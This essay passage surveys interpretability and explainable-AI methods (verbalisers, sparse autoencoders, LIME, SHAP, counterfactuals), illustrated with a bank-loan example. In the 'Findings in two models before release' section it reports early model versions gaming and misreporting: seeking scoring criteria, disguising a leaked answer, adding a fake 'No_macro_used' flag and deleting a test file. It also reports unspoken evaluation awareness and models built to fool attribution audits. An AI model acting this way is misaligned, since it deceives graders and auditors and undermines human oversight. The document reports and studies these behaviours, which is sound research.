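The paragraphs can score well and still be false, because training scores them only on the rebuilt vector. The two models could in principle develop a private code, in which a remark about the weather stood for a refused loan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such a code by paraphrasing the paragraphs, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

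But a sentence can help the reconstructor and still be false. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser wrote that the text referred to a particular chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. The passage did not mention that chronicle, but the name still indicates the right subject. When single claims were deleted, removing true ones harmed reconstruction most, and removing false but related ones harmed it more than removing unrelated ones, though these differences were noisy. The rate of false claims also stayed roughly flat during training while reconstruction improved, which is direct evidence that reconstruction can improve without the claims becoming more accurate.

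The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it might also infer something from *h* that the original model never worked out. A reader can check a claim about the input against the input, but has no similar way to check a claim that the model suspects a trick. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust broad themes more than details, and put more weight on claims that recur at several tokens. The evidence for both habits comes from tests of claims about the input, and nobody knows whether they work equally well for claims about the model's reasoning.

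Steering gives a partial check. Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about someone who grabs a carrot, and the verbaliser's text at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in that text to fit a mouse instead, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two resulting vectors. With strong enough steering, the rabbit disappeared from the rhyme, but only about half of the attempts gave the intended result.

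In another experiment, the system prompt stated that even numbers earned a reward and the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. After the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbaliser's text and steered the model accordingly, it gave odd numbers much more often. This is better evidence than the rhyme experiment, because the edit did not mention the new answer. However, the behaviour was fragile and did not seem to occur when the researchers used the model through its public interface.

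### Findings in two models before release

The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists sparse autoencoder features, attribution graphs and activation oracles (an early name for verbalisers) among the tools Anthropic used to investigate the model. One investigation concerned early training versions that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In the transcript that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discuss most fully, the verbaliser's text referred to Russian before the user had written anything obviously connected with Russia. The user later mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". In five transcripts, each with a different language, the verbaliser's text referred to that language well before the model switched to it, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero.

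The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is probably the most convincing finding, because anyone with access to the data can inspect the faulty examples, whatever they think of the verbaliser. It also shows that studying activations can reveal a problem outside the model, in this case an error in how people had prepared the data.

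For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to monitor the later part of training. Researchers chose features connected with deception, unsafe behaviour and similar concepts, and flagged any transcript in which one of these features was more active than in about 99 percent of a comparison set. Software then grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded uninteresting ones, such as those in which the model was only reading about deception. People reviewed the most worrying groups. In one flagged transcript, the model searched the file system for the criteria that would determine its score, and found them.

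Anthropic also examined a few cases in which early versions covered up what they had done. In one, the model had instructions not to read certain database records that contained the answer to its task, but a search it had written too broadly returned the answer anyway. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests an accident. Once the answer appeared, features connected with cheating became active. The model submitted the leaked figure and widened the margin of error around it to avoid suspicion. The internal evidence helped to distinguish the accident from what followed, although the model also wrote openly that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Anthropic did not observe such cover-ups in the final version.

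In another training transcript, the internal evidence has less support from other sources. The model had to complete a task without macros, which are small automation scripts. It used them anyway and added an unused line, "No_macro_used=True". The verbaliser's text described this line as a trick to mislead whatever graded the work, while the model's own text did not mention grading. Anthropic did not test whether the representation of a grader influenced what the model did. In a similar case, the model deleted a test file. The verbaliser's text referred to grading at about 10 percent of tokens, but the sparse autoencoder showed no feature for it. Anthropic trusts the verbaliser here and suspects that its autoencoder was too small. This may be right, but a fault in the verbaliser could also explain the disagreement.

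Both models also showed evaluation awareness, meaning that a model represents that it is being tested, whether or not its responses mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations. They took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if the verbaliser's text for at least one token referred to a test. More than 5 percent of transcripts met this criterion on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model's responses never mentioned suspecting a test.

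For comparison, the researchers examined 50 transcripts from the internal use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. They counted two as showing awareness of being tested, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. With only 50 transcripts, the true rate for ordinary use could plausibly be anywhere from below 1 percent to about 14 percent, so a rate barely above 5 percent on an evaluation is not clearly higher than in ordinary use. Changing the prompts provides better evidence. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic, measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise. Steering the model towards or against a representation of being tested also changed measured awareness in the expected direction.

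The measure is useful for comparing conditions, but it does not give the probability that the model assigns to being tested. It can also miss awareness that the model states openly. In an evaluation where the model could blackmail an engineer, the verbaliser detected awareness in fewer transcripts than the model stated it in, apparently because the 50 tokens often missed the passage where the model did so.

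The figures for Mythos Preview instead count individual model turns in conversations with an automated auditor. Anthropic first removed conversations that openly mentioned evaluation or monitoring. Of the remaining turns, 83.0 percent showed no awareness of being evaluated, 9.4 percent were ambiguous and 7.6 percent showed awareness, which the model mostly did not express. In 465 Claude Code transcripts with about 2,700 turns, seven turns (roughly 0.3 percent) showed unspoken awareness and none showed it openly. However, Anthropic notes that false signs of awareness may be more common in real conversations with higher stakes. A simple probe for the same concept was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser. Steering an early version of the model against evaluation awareness moderately increased some kinds of misbehaviour, so evaluation awareness is also a problem for anyone who relies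 on behavioural tests.

### Plausible findings in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the fish's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. A scanner measures many places at once, so some will seem predictive by chance unless the analyst corrects for the number of comparisons.

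*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. Its demonstration uses BERT, an older language model, with random numbers in place of its trained parameters. The analysis compared patterns in the network's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews with whether each review was positive or negative. Many comparisons passed the usual 5 percent significance threshold, as some would by luck, and a probe predicted the sentiment with some success. This is possible because even a random network turns different words into different vectors, so the probe can learn the difference between "wonderful" and "dreadful" by itself.

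The same paper collects such results for other methods, including causal ones. Sparse autoencoders have found apparently meaningful features in randomly initialised language models. Searches for circuits in small networks have returned many incompatible circuits, including some for random networks. Feature attribution, which scores the parts of an input, can produce convincing maps of important pixels even after the model's parameters have been scrambled.

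The suggested first remedy is to run the same analysis on the trained network and on random networks of the same design. Suppose the investigator's probe for conflicting addresses reaches 85 percent accuracy. That looks impressive beside the 50 percent of a coin toss, but much less so if probes on random networks reach 82. With *B* random networks, she can calculate

*p* = (1 + the number of random networks that do at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

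With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 5 percent, so the test need not take much computation. Comparing against random networks can rule out only one rival explanation. She could also scramble only the later stages to find out whether they contribute anything, and shuffle the probe's labels to find out whether the probe is learning by itself.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this a low bar, because a finding can pass it and still be one of several explanations that fit equally well. Suppose the model has two routes to a refusal, one from the risk score and one from low income, and either is enough on its own. Blocking only one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests one route at a time may conclude that neither matters. Another, who isolates each route, may report whichever she finds first as *the* mechanism. Statisticians call such a question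 non-identifiable, because the evidence does not single out one answer. More data of the same kind will not help, but blocking both routes together would.

The paper therefore proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a simplified model of the network and fix three things in advance: a distribution *μ* of questions that it should answer, a set of permitted explanations, and a measure *D* of error. The quality of an explanation *e* is then its average error,

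*L*(*e*) = E[*D*(the network's answer to *q*, *e*'s answer to *q*)], with *q* drawn from *μ*.

If several explanations have the same lowest error, researchers should report all of them. A defender of mechanistic explanation might reply that a network carries out one particular algorithm, regardless of the statistics. According to the paper, this may be so, but researchers still need evidence to identify that algorithm.

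The framework exempts exploratory work that only generates hypotheses, which includes much of the work done with verbalisers. The objection does not undermine the finding about language switching, because the researchers later found the faulty training data. Anthropic's steering experiments include random directions as a comparison, and its figures for evaluation awareness include ordinary use. The objection applies more strongly to the findings about graders, which rest mainly on the verbaliser's text and were not tested by any intervention.

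### The dispute over legible neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had made networks seem more tangled inside than they are. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and earlier helped develop the study of single neurons at OpenAI. A neuron here is a small unit in a processing stage whose activation is a single number.

Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in the image model InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. If this is right, single neurons are poor units of explanation, and researchers need sparse autoencoders or something like them to separate the concepts.

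Cammarata thinks researchers misread the evidence for superposition. He retrained InceptionV1 with later design improvements but the same size and training data, and reports that 99 to 100 percent of neurons in the last stage became easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. He thinks most neurons that seem to mix ideas in other networks have extended from one idea to neighbouring ones during training. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy" and finally to "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters. For Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90 percent of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation) have one main job, 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. He warns that these figures are preliminary and depend on what counts as one job.

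*MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim* (2026), a news summary, gives some of the replies. Christopher Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of how the leading models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic view of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall outlook much. Cammarata said that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that researchers still don't know how much combinations of neurons matter.

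Cammarata's 90 percent and Hilton's 0.01 percent conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Cammarata counts neurons whose function a person can name. Hilton is talking about how much of the model's workings anyone understands, which also depends on how millions of neurons combine. Someone who can name every neuron's function may still be unable to explain why the model behaves as it does.

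Later work supports part of each position. Goodfire's technical paper, which followed in November, kept only the most active 7.8 percent of certain neurons for each token in one model and found that the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same error limit to 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold. A person tracing a decision has to account for all of those neurons, so larger models may become harder to explain even if every neuron has a clear label. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises Goodfire's work but points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques apply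 to models with unpublished designs.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines whether single neurons are useful in practice. In open models, neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons steered behaviour about as well as trained methods. These results are reasonable evidence against the view that neurons are too tangled to use, but they are compatible with Hilton's view that most of the computation remains unexplained.

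### Does it make models safer?

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey mechanistic interpretability, including its use for editing what a model knows, steering its behaviour and monitoring it. They regard standard behavioural safety measures as unreliable against sophisticated failures such as deception, which is the main argument for looking inside the model. But they write that it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable and sufficient for those failures. They list false confidence based on partial or incorrect understanding as a risk, and they consider it an open problem when mechanistic understanding is necessary at all.

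Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a controlled test of whether two kinds of autoencoder help an AI agent find the root cause of a model's odd behaviours. Other researchers had trained the small model under investigation to exploit known biases in the software that scored its answers, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could identify the root cause without seeing any of the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The natural language autoencoder did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agents found, but it helped them connect those behaviours to a common cause. When the agents could search the part of the training data that described the biases, the search worked well and the natural language autoencoder added nothing.

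These tools have helped people find faulty training data and diagnose a model with a planted fault. The researchers knew what the planted fault was and could score the agents against it. Nobody knows the right answer for a new model, so finding no fault with these tools is much weaker evidence than finding one. Computation also limits their use, since a verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for every activation and becomes impractical on whole transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

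### What the activations leave out of the loan case

A complete and correct account of the model's internals would settle whether the model represented the conflict between the addresses, and whether that representation affected the draft. If the model never represented the conflict, an engineer might change how the prompt presents the two addresses. If it represented the conflict and wrote the draft anyway, she might add an instruction to stop, or ask the developer for different training.

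The account would not explain the 11 percent, because a separate program had already produced that figure from a file the retrieval software chose. It would also not fully explain the letter's exact wording, since the surrounding software picks the tokens.

The bank might not be able to obtain the account in any case. If it rents the model over the internet, it normally receives the model's text but not its activations. The model's owner could recompute the activations later, but only if the bank had kept the exact prompt and the owner had kept the same version of the model.

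The account would also leave out the officer, the screen and the committee that chose the limit. Nobody would need it to prevent a repeat of the error, because the retrieval software could compare the two addresses before passing a file to the model.

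## Explaining a single output by changing its inputs

A bank that rents its language model can't see the activations, but it can run the model again on a different input. It can change one figure on the application form and see whether the decision changes. Most of the standard methods of explainable AI do this systematically. Feature attribution scores each part of an input by its contribution to one output. A feature here is an item of input, such as the applicant's income or a word in her letter, rather than a direction in a network's activations. A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ for the output to change.

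Researchers call these methods post hoc because they explain a model after its training. According to Afroogh and colleagues, they became mainstream after 2016, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, began a programme that funded them. Models that people can read from the start received less attention, though they make it easiest to see what an explanation should provide.

### Models that people can read

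Suppose the bank's scoring tool were the following rule, with debts and income in thousands of euros:

risk (in percent) = 5 + 0.5 × debts − 0.1 × income

The tool received debts of 16,000 euros from the credit file and an income of 20,000 euros from the application form, so it calculated the risk as 5 + 8 − 2 = 11 percent. Anyone who can do the sum can see that the debts raised the risk most, and that debts of 10,000 euros would have brought it down to the bank's limit of 8 percent. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, remark that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.

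Mittelstadt calls this intrinsic interpretability and repeats a distinction between understanding the whole model at once, understanding each of its parts, and understanding the procedure that trained it. If a rule is long, a person may be able to understand only its individual parts. *Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) points out that even linear formulas and decision trees become hard to follow when they have many features. A weighted sum also can't read or draft a letter, so the bank would still need another way to study its assistant.

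### LIME: a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It fits a readable model to the behaviour of an unreadable one in the neighbourhood of a single input. One of their examples is a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". To explain its verdict on one post, LIME makes many copies of the post with random words removed, runs the classifier on every copy, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. It then fits a linear formula *g* with a limited number of words by minimising

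Σ *π*(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]², where *π*(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / *σ*²)

Here *x* is the original post, each *z* is an altered copy of it, *f* is the classifier, *D* is a measure of distance and *σ* sets the width of the neighbourhood. The explanation is the set of weights *g* assigns to the words.

The classifier was right on 94 percent of the posts held back for testing. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are unrelated to religion or atheism. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those belonged to the "Atheism" class. The test posts came from the same collection, so measuring accuracy on them could not reveal the problem.

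The result can depend on the width of the neighbourhood. Suppose the bank's real scoring tool is more complicated than the rule above. For someone with the applicant's income, its estimate jumps from 7 to 11 percent when debts pass 15,000 euros and stays flat on either side. If an analyst counts only variants within 500 euros of the 16,000 in the file, the estimate never changes and debts get a weight of zero. If she counts variants within 5,000 euros, debts get a large weight. Both results are correct, since a small change in the applicant's debts doesn't affect the estimate but a larger one can. But an officer who saw only one of them would get a poor idea of how the tool works.

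*Why Should I Trust You?* acknowledges that a linear formula may fit badly if the model is highly non-linear even near the input, and that the chosen features can't represent some behaviour. For example, no single patch of a picture explains why a model calls sepia-toned photographs "retro". *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that LIME's explanations are themselves uncertain because the sampling is random.

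Afroogh and colleagues object more generally to stand-in models. They argue that if a stand-in matched the original completely, the original would already be readable and need no explanation, and that otherwise the stand-in is unfaithful or its faithfulness is unknown. This objection seems too strong, because an analyst can measure how well *g* predicts *f* on the altered copies, as Ribeiro and colleagues recommend, and a formula that fits well near one applicant can be informative about her case even if it is wrong about everyone else. Mittelstadt more usefully describes an approximation as a tool from which people can derive explanatory statements, each accurate for only part of the model.

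### Counterfactual explanations: the nearest approval

The applicant may have little use for a set of weights. She wants to know what would have got her the loan. A counterfactual explanation answers this by searching for the input *x*′ that is closest to hers and leads to a different decision:

minimise *d*(*x*, *x*′) subject to risk(*x*′) ≤ 8 percent

For the tool with the jump, the answer might be "the bank would have approved your application if your debts had been 15,000 euros instead of 16,000". This answer includes both the fact and the foil, so it suits the contrastive questions that Miller describes. It reveals little about the model, and the bank can check it by running the tool on the changed figures. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) groups counterfactuals with their logical opposite, anchors, which state changes that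 would leave the output the same. An anchor here might be "with these debts, your age made no difference".

There is usually more than one counterfactual. A higher income might also have brought the risk below 8 percent, and which change counts as smaller depends on whether *d* measures euros, percentages or the effort of making the change. An unrestricted search may return a change the applicant can't make, such as a different date of birth. The search also changes one feature while keeping the others fixed, which people often can't do. If the applicant changed jobs to earn more, she would also have less time with her current employer, which might raise her estimated risk.

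A counterfactual can be true of the tool and still be bad advice. The bank may retrain the tool before she applies again. And in this case the debts belong to another customer, so the bank would be telling her to pay off 1,000 euros that she doesn't owe.

### SHAP: sharing out an output

When features interact, there is no obvious way to say how much each one contributed. SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced, applies a solution from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how players should divide what they earn together when each player's contribution depends on who else takes part. He proposed giving each player the average of their contributions over every order in which the players could join. SHAP treats the features as players and divides among them the difference between the output being explained and the average output.

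Let *F* be the set of all features and *v*(*S*) the model's output when only the features in the group *S* are known. The Shapley value of feature *i* is

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum covers every group *S* that leaves out *i*. The second bracket is the change in the output when *i* joins *S*. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

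Suppose a model at the bank uses only income and debts to estimate the probability that an application will be approved. It gives 0.10 for the applicant's figures, 0.50 (the average for all applicants) when neither feature is known, 0.40 when only her income is known, and 0.30 when only her debts are known. The two features can be added in two orders, so each fraction is ½.

- Income lowers the probability by 0.10 if it comes first (0.50 to 0.40) and by 0.20 if it comes second (0.30 to 0.10). Its Shapley value is −0.15.
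- Debts lower it by 0.20 if they come first (0.50 to 0.30) and by 0.30 if they come second (0.40 to 0.10). Their Shapley value is −0.25.

The two values add up to −0.40, which is the whole distance from 0.50 to 0.10.

Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores of this kind with three properties. Local accuracy means that the scores and the average output add up to the output being explained. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input scores zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination with other features, its score does not fall.

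Exact values are expensive because the number of combinations doubles with every feature. Twenty features already give more than a million, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that always works. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates the values by fitting a weighted linear formula to sampled combinations, much as LIME does. They show that the formula returns Shapley values if a combination with *s* of *M* features present has the weight

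(*M* − 1) / [ C(*M*, *s*) × *s* × (*M* − *s*) ]

where C(*M*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* features out of *M*. With four features, a combination with one or three present has a weight of 0.25, and a combination with two present has 0.125. LIME's weights follow similarity to the original input instead, so the two methods can give different scores for the same model.

### What does "income unknown" mean?

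The bank's model can't run without an income. To find its output "with only the debts known", software has to fill in a range of incomes and average the results. The 0.30 came from combining the debts in the file with the incomes of all past applicants. But people with large debts may earn less. If the software instead draws incomes only from applicants with similar debts, the average might be 0.15.

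Everything else can stay the same, including the model and the rule for filling in missing debts. When neither feature is known, the software averages over complete past applications, so the figure for that case stays at 0.50.

| | Incomes from all applicants | Incomes from applicants with similar debts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither known | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Income only | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Debts only | 0.30 | 0.15 |
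| Both known | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Score for income | −0.15 | −0.075 |
| Score for debts | −0.25 | −0.325 |

The score for income has halved, although the model treats the applicant exactly as before. Drawing incomes from all applicants tests how the model responds to these debts when they are paired with an unrelated income. If the incomes come only from applicants with similar debts, the result is the output someone would expect from the model if they knew only the debts. Large debts are a sign of low income, so this second method assigns to the debts part of the blame that the first assigns to income.

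Filling in values from all applicants creates people who don't exist, such as a nineteen-year-old with thirty years at the same firm, and the model's output for them may be meaningless. Filling in values from similar applicants can give a nonzero score to a feature the model never uses. Suppose a model looks only at debts and outputs 0.10 for the debts in the file. Knowing that the income is low makes large debts more likely, so the expected output might fall from 0.50 to 0.40 when only income is known. Income then scores −0.05, the average of −0.10 and 0. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that a feature the model ignores is certain to score zero only if the software fills in values without regard to the known features.

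The uniqueness proof applies only after somebody has fixed *v*, so it does not settle the choice. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by drawing incomes from similar applicants, but then simplify the computation by assuming that features are independent, which amounts to drawing incomes from all applicants. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) note that the two rules agree only when the features are independent, which income and debt rarely are. They conclude that every attribution method makes such assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them along with the scores.

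Neither column gives the effect of changing the applicant's income. If the bank kept the debts in her file and replaced only her income with each applicant's income in turn, the average probability would rise from 0.10 to 0.30. This difference of 0.20 doesn't match the income score in either column.

### Maps that ignore the model, and methods that disagree

Early critics tested whether attributions depend on the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues examined saliency maps, which are attributions that highlight the pixels with the most influence on an image's label. They replaced the trained parameters of image networks with random numbers and compared the maps before and after. Maps from some methods changed clearly, as they should, but others still traced the outline of the object even though the network no longer recognised anything. *The Dead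 Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the same check to methods that read activations.

Different methods also give different explanations of the same output. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical feature rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Sarpong and Commey think it usually makes no sense to ask which method is correct, because each rests on different assumptions. The example of the missing income supports them. But then a bank can compare several methods before writing to the applicant and choose the explanation that suits it best. A checklist helps only if the bank has to choose its method in advance.

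A dishonest developer can also design a model to mislead these methods. LIME and many versions of SHAP run the model on artificial inputs, which often look unlike any real one. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues built classifiers that used race or gender to decide on real records but switched to a harmless rule when a record looked artificial. The explanations then tended to attribute decisions to the harmless feature, though the trick worked less reliably against SHAP. A bank could hide a rule about place of birth in the same way. To catch it, an auditor would have to study decisions on real applications as well.

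### Impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that inferring from a negative score for income that a higher income would help can be no better than guessing, though people often read scores this way. The result covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output. It is linear if a feature that acts independently of the others gets the score it would get on its own. SHAP is one such method, and so is Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's gradients along a straight line from a baseline input to the real one.

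For example, if a model uses only income, completeness requires the income score to equal the output minus the average. Two models might both give the applicant 0.10 and average 0.50 over everybody, so both give income a score of −0.40. As her income increases, the probability rises immediately in one model but falls further before rising in the other. The scores match because they depend only on her output and the average, not on whether the curve rises or falls at her income. Likewise, a score of zero means only that her output equals the average, and the curve may still be steep at her income.

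The theorem extends this to many features, for any class of models flexible enough to contain such pairs, which includes ordinary neural networks. Suppose someone uses the score to decide whether the output rises or falls with a feature. Let *a* be the guaranteed chance of a correct answer for models where it rises, and *b* for models where it falls. Then

*a* + *b* ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves *a* + *b* = 1 without any score.

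This result concerns the worst case, and the methods might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. For 20 examples per network, they used attribution scores to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. They determined the true answers by varying each feature over a small range and running the network again. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, perhaps because networks trained on such data can be quite simple, but no method did well on images.

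These findings are a strong reason not to use SHAP for advice on how to get a loan. SHAP can still be used to divide up the distance from the average, which is what Shapley's formula does, but few applicants would ask for that. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question first and then running the model many times to answer it. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect sensitivity to any of ten features more than 90 percent of the time with no false alarms, provided the output can't change faster than the input. That many runs would take little computing for a scoring tool but a great deal for a language model that drafts letters.

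### The same data, a different reason

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves a more recent theorem about ranking features by how much a model relies on them. When two features carry nearly the same information, such as salary and bonus, training the same kind of model twice with different random choices can produce two models that are about equally accurate but rank the features in opposite orders. So no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same when the bank retrains, and also avoid ties. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics.

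They then simulated a lender with 10,000 applications, five related kinds of income and three unrelated features. They trained 25 models and took the top-ranked feature as the reason for each refusal. Of 6,602 refused applicants, 43.2 percent got a different top reason depending on which model the lender used. They built the simulation to show the effect, so that figure is not an estimate for real banks. In 32,581 real loans from Lending Club, a US lending company, they found no unstable pairs. Some of those features were also strongly correlated, but one of each pair clearly mattered more than the other. In a well-known set of 1,000 German loans, however, two features swapped places in 40 percent of comparisons.

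Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging the scores over 25 or more models and reporting a tie where the features are interchangeable. In their simulation, this made every top reason stable. The average is more useful to a scientist who wants to know which factors predict default, but it can be less useful to a refused applicant, because one particular model scored her application and the average may hide the feature that model relied on. The instability does not make the original score wrong, since "salary" was still the reason for this model's output, even though another model trained on the same data might have refused her for a different reason.

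### Do people decide better with an explanation?

A faithful explanation can still be useless to the loan officer, who needs it to help her sign the good drafts and stop the bad ones. Some early experiments suggested that explanations can worsen over-reliance, which here means signing too many bad drafts.

In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The help improved their results. Adding explanations did not improve them further, but made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether or not it was right. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested readable models on 3,800 participants, who used them to estimate apartment prices. People who could see a short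 formula were better at predicting the model's output. But those who could see inside the model were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at.

Explanations can also raise trust without conveying any information. A placebo explanation, such as "we recommend this meal because our algorithm selected it", is phrased as a reason but has no content. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband and colleagues (2019) gave 30 people recommendations from a nutrition app with a real explanation, a placebo or none. The placebo produced about as much trust as the real explanation. With about ten people in each group, this result is only suggestive, but it is a good reason to include a placebo group in larger experiments, because a study that compares real explanations only with none can't separate the effect of their content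 from the effect of being offered a reason.

Haag's meta-analysis gives a better overall estimate than any single experiment. It pools 33 studies from 27 articles, three times as many articles as a 2022 meta-analysis. In each study, participants made decisions with two possible answers, and Haag measured the share they got right. Haag reports effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's results vary.

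| Comparison | Participants | Effect | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI predictions with explanations, against no support | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI predictions with explanations, against AI predictions alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

Most of the benefit evidently comes from the predictions. If people's results follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.09 means that a randomly chosen person with explanations does better than a randomly chosen person without them about 52.5 percent of the time.

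Even this estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for instance from poor randomisation or dropping participants. In the comparison with AI predictions alone, the effect was 0.28 in high-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in low-risk studies, where it could easily be due to chance. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect falls to 0.07 and its confidence interval includes zero.

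The kind of explanation made no clear difference. Feature attribution had an effect of 0.11, showing similar examples had an effect of 0.07, and counterfactuals had an effect of −0.02. The interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21, so they could still help or harm noticeably.

A small effect on accuracy can also hide over-reliance. Suppose an officer reviews 100 drafts, of which 90 are right. Without explanations, she signs 80 of the right ones and stops 5 of the wrong ones, making 85 correct decisions. With explanations, she trusts the assistant more. She signs 86 of the right ones but stops only 2 of the wrong ones, making 88 correct decisions. Her accuracy has gone up, but three more applicants have received a wrong letter. Researchers therefore need to report separately what people do when the system is right and when it is wrong.

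### Where explanations do help

Defenders of explanations can reply that people need more time to learn from them than a short experiment allows. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that researchers have paid too little attention to how people learn when they work with AI. A loan officer sees thousands of applications and eventually learns which borrowers repaid, so she might notice that the tool's estimates are poor whenever a certain feature dominates. Haag's meta-analysis can't test this, because it left out studies that gave explanations only after a task to help with the next one. The reply is reasonable and explains why the measured effect might be too low, but it doesn't yet show that the effect is too low.

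Another reply, which Haag favours, is that an average over very different tasks hides the cases in which explanations work. Haag argues that an explanation has to fit the task. In one medical imaging study discussed in the meta-analysis, explanations that pointed to the relevant features were associated with less mental effort and better results than ones that described the model's overall logic. Five unusual results account for most of the variation between the studies, but without them the average effect is still only 0.10, so the typical benefit in these experiments was small.

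The best-supported use is debugging by developers. A developer who learns that the newsgroup classifier relies on the word "Posting" can remove the headers, retrain the classifier and see whether the problem has gone. She doesn't have to trust the explanation, because she can test what it suggests. *X-SYS* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) reports that organisations use explanations of single outputs mainly as internal tools for developers. Even Afroogh and colleagues, who want the field to stop explaining black boxes to users, accept that the tools are useful for debugging.

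Bello and colleagues argue that users should be able to question an explanation and help refine it. Afroogh and colleagues cite a review by Hoffman that is consistent with this. The review found seven kinds of explanation in 34 systems, and those that adapt to the user's responses contributed most to understanding but were used least. With an agent such as the bank's assistant, users would also need to ask about the steps before the final output.

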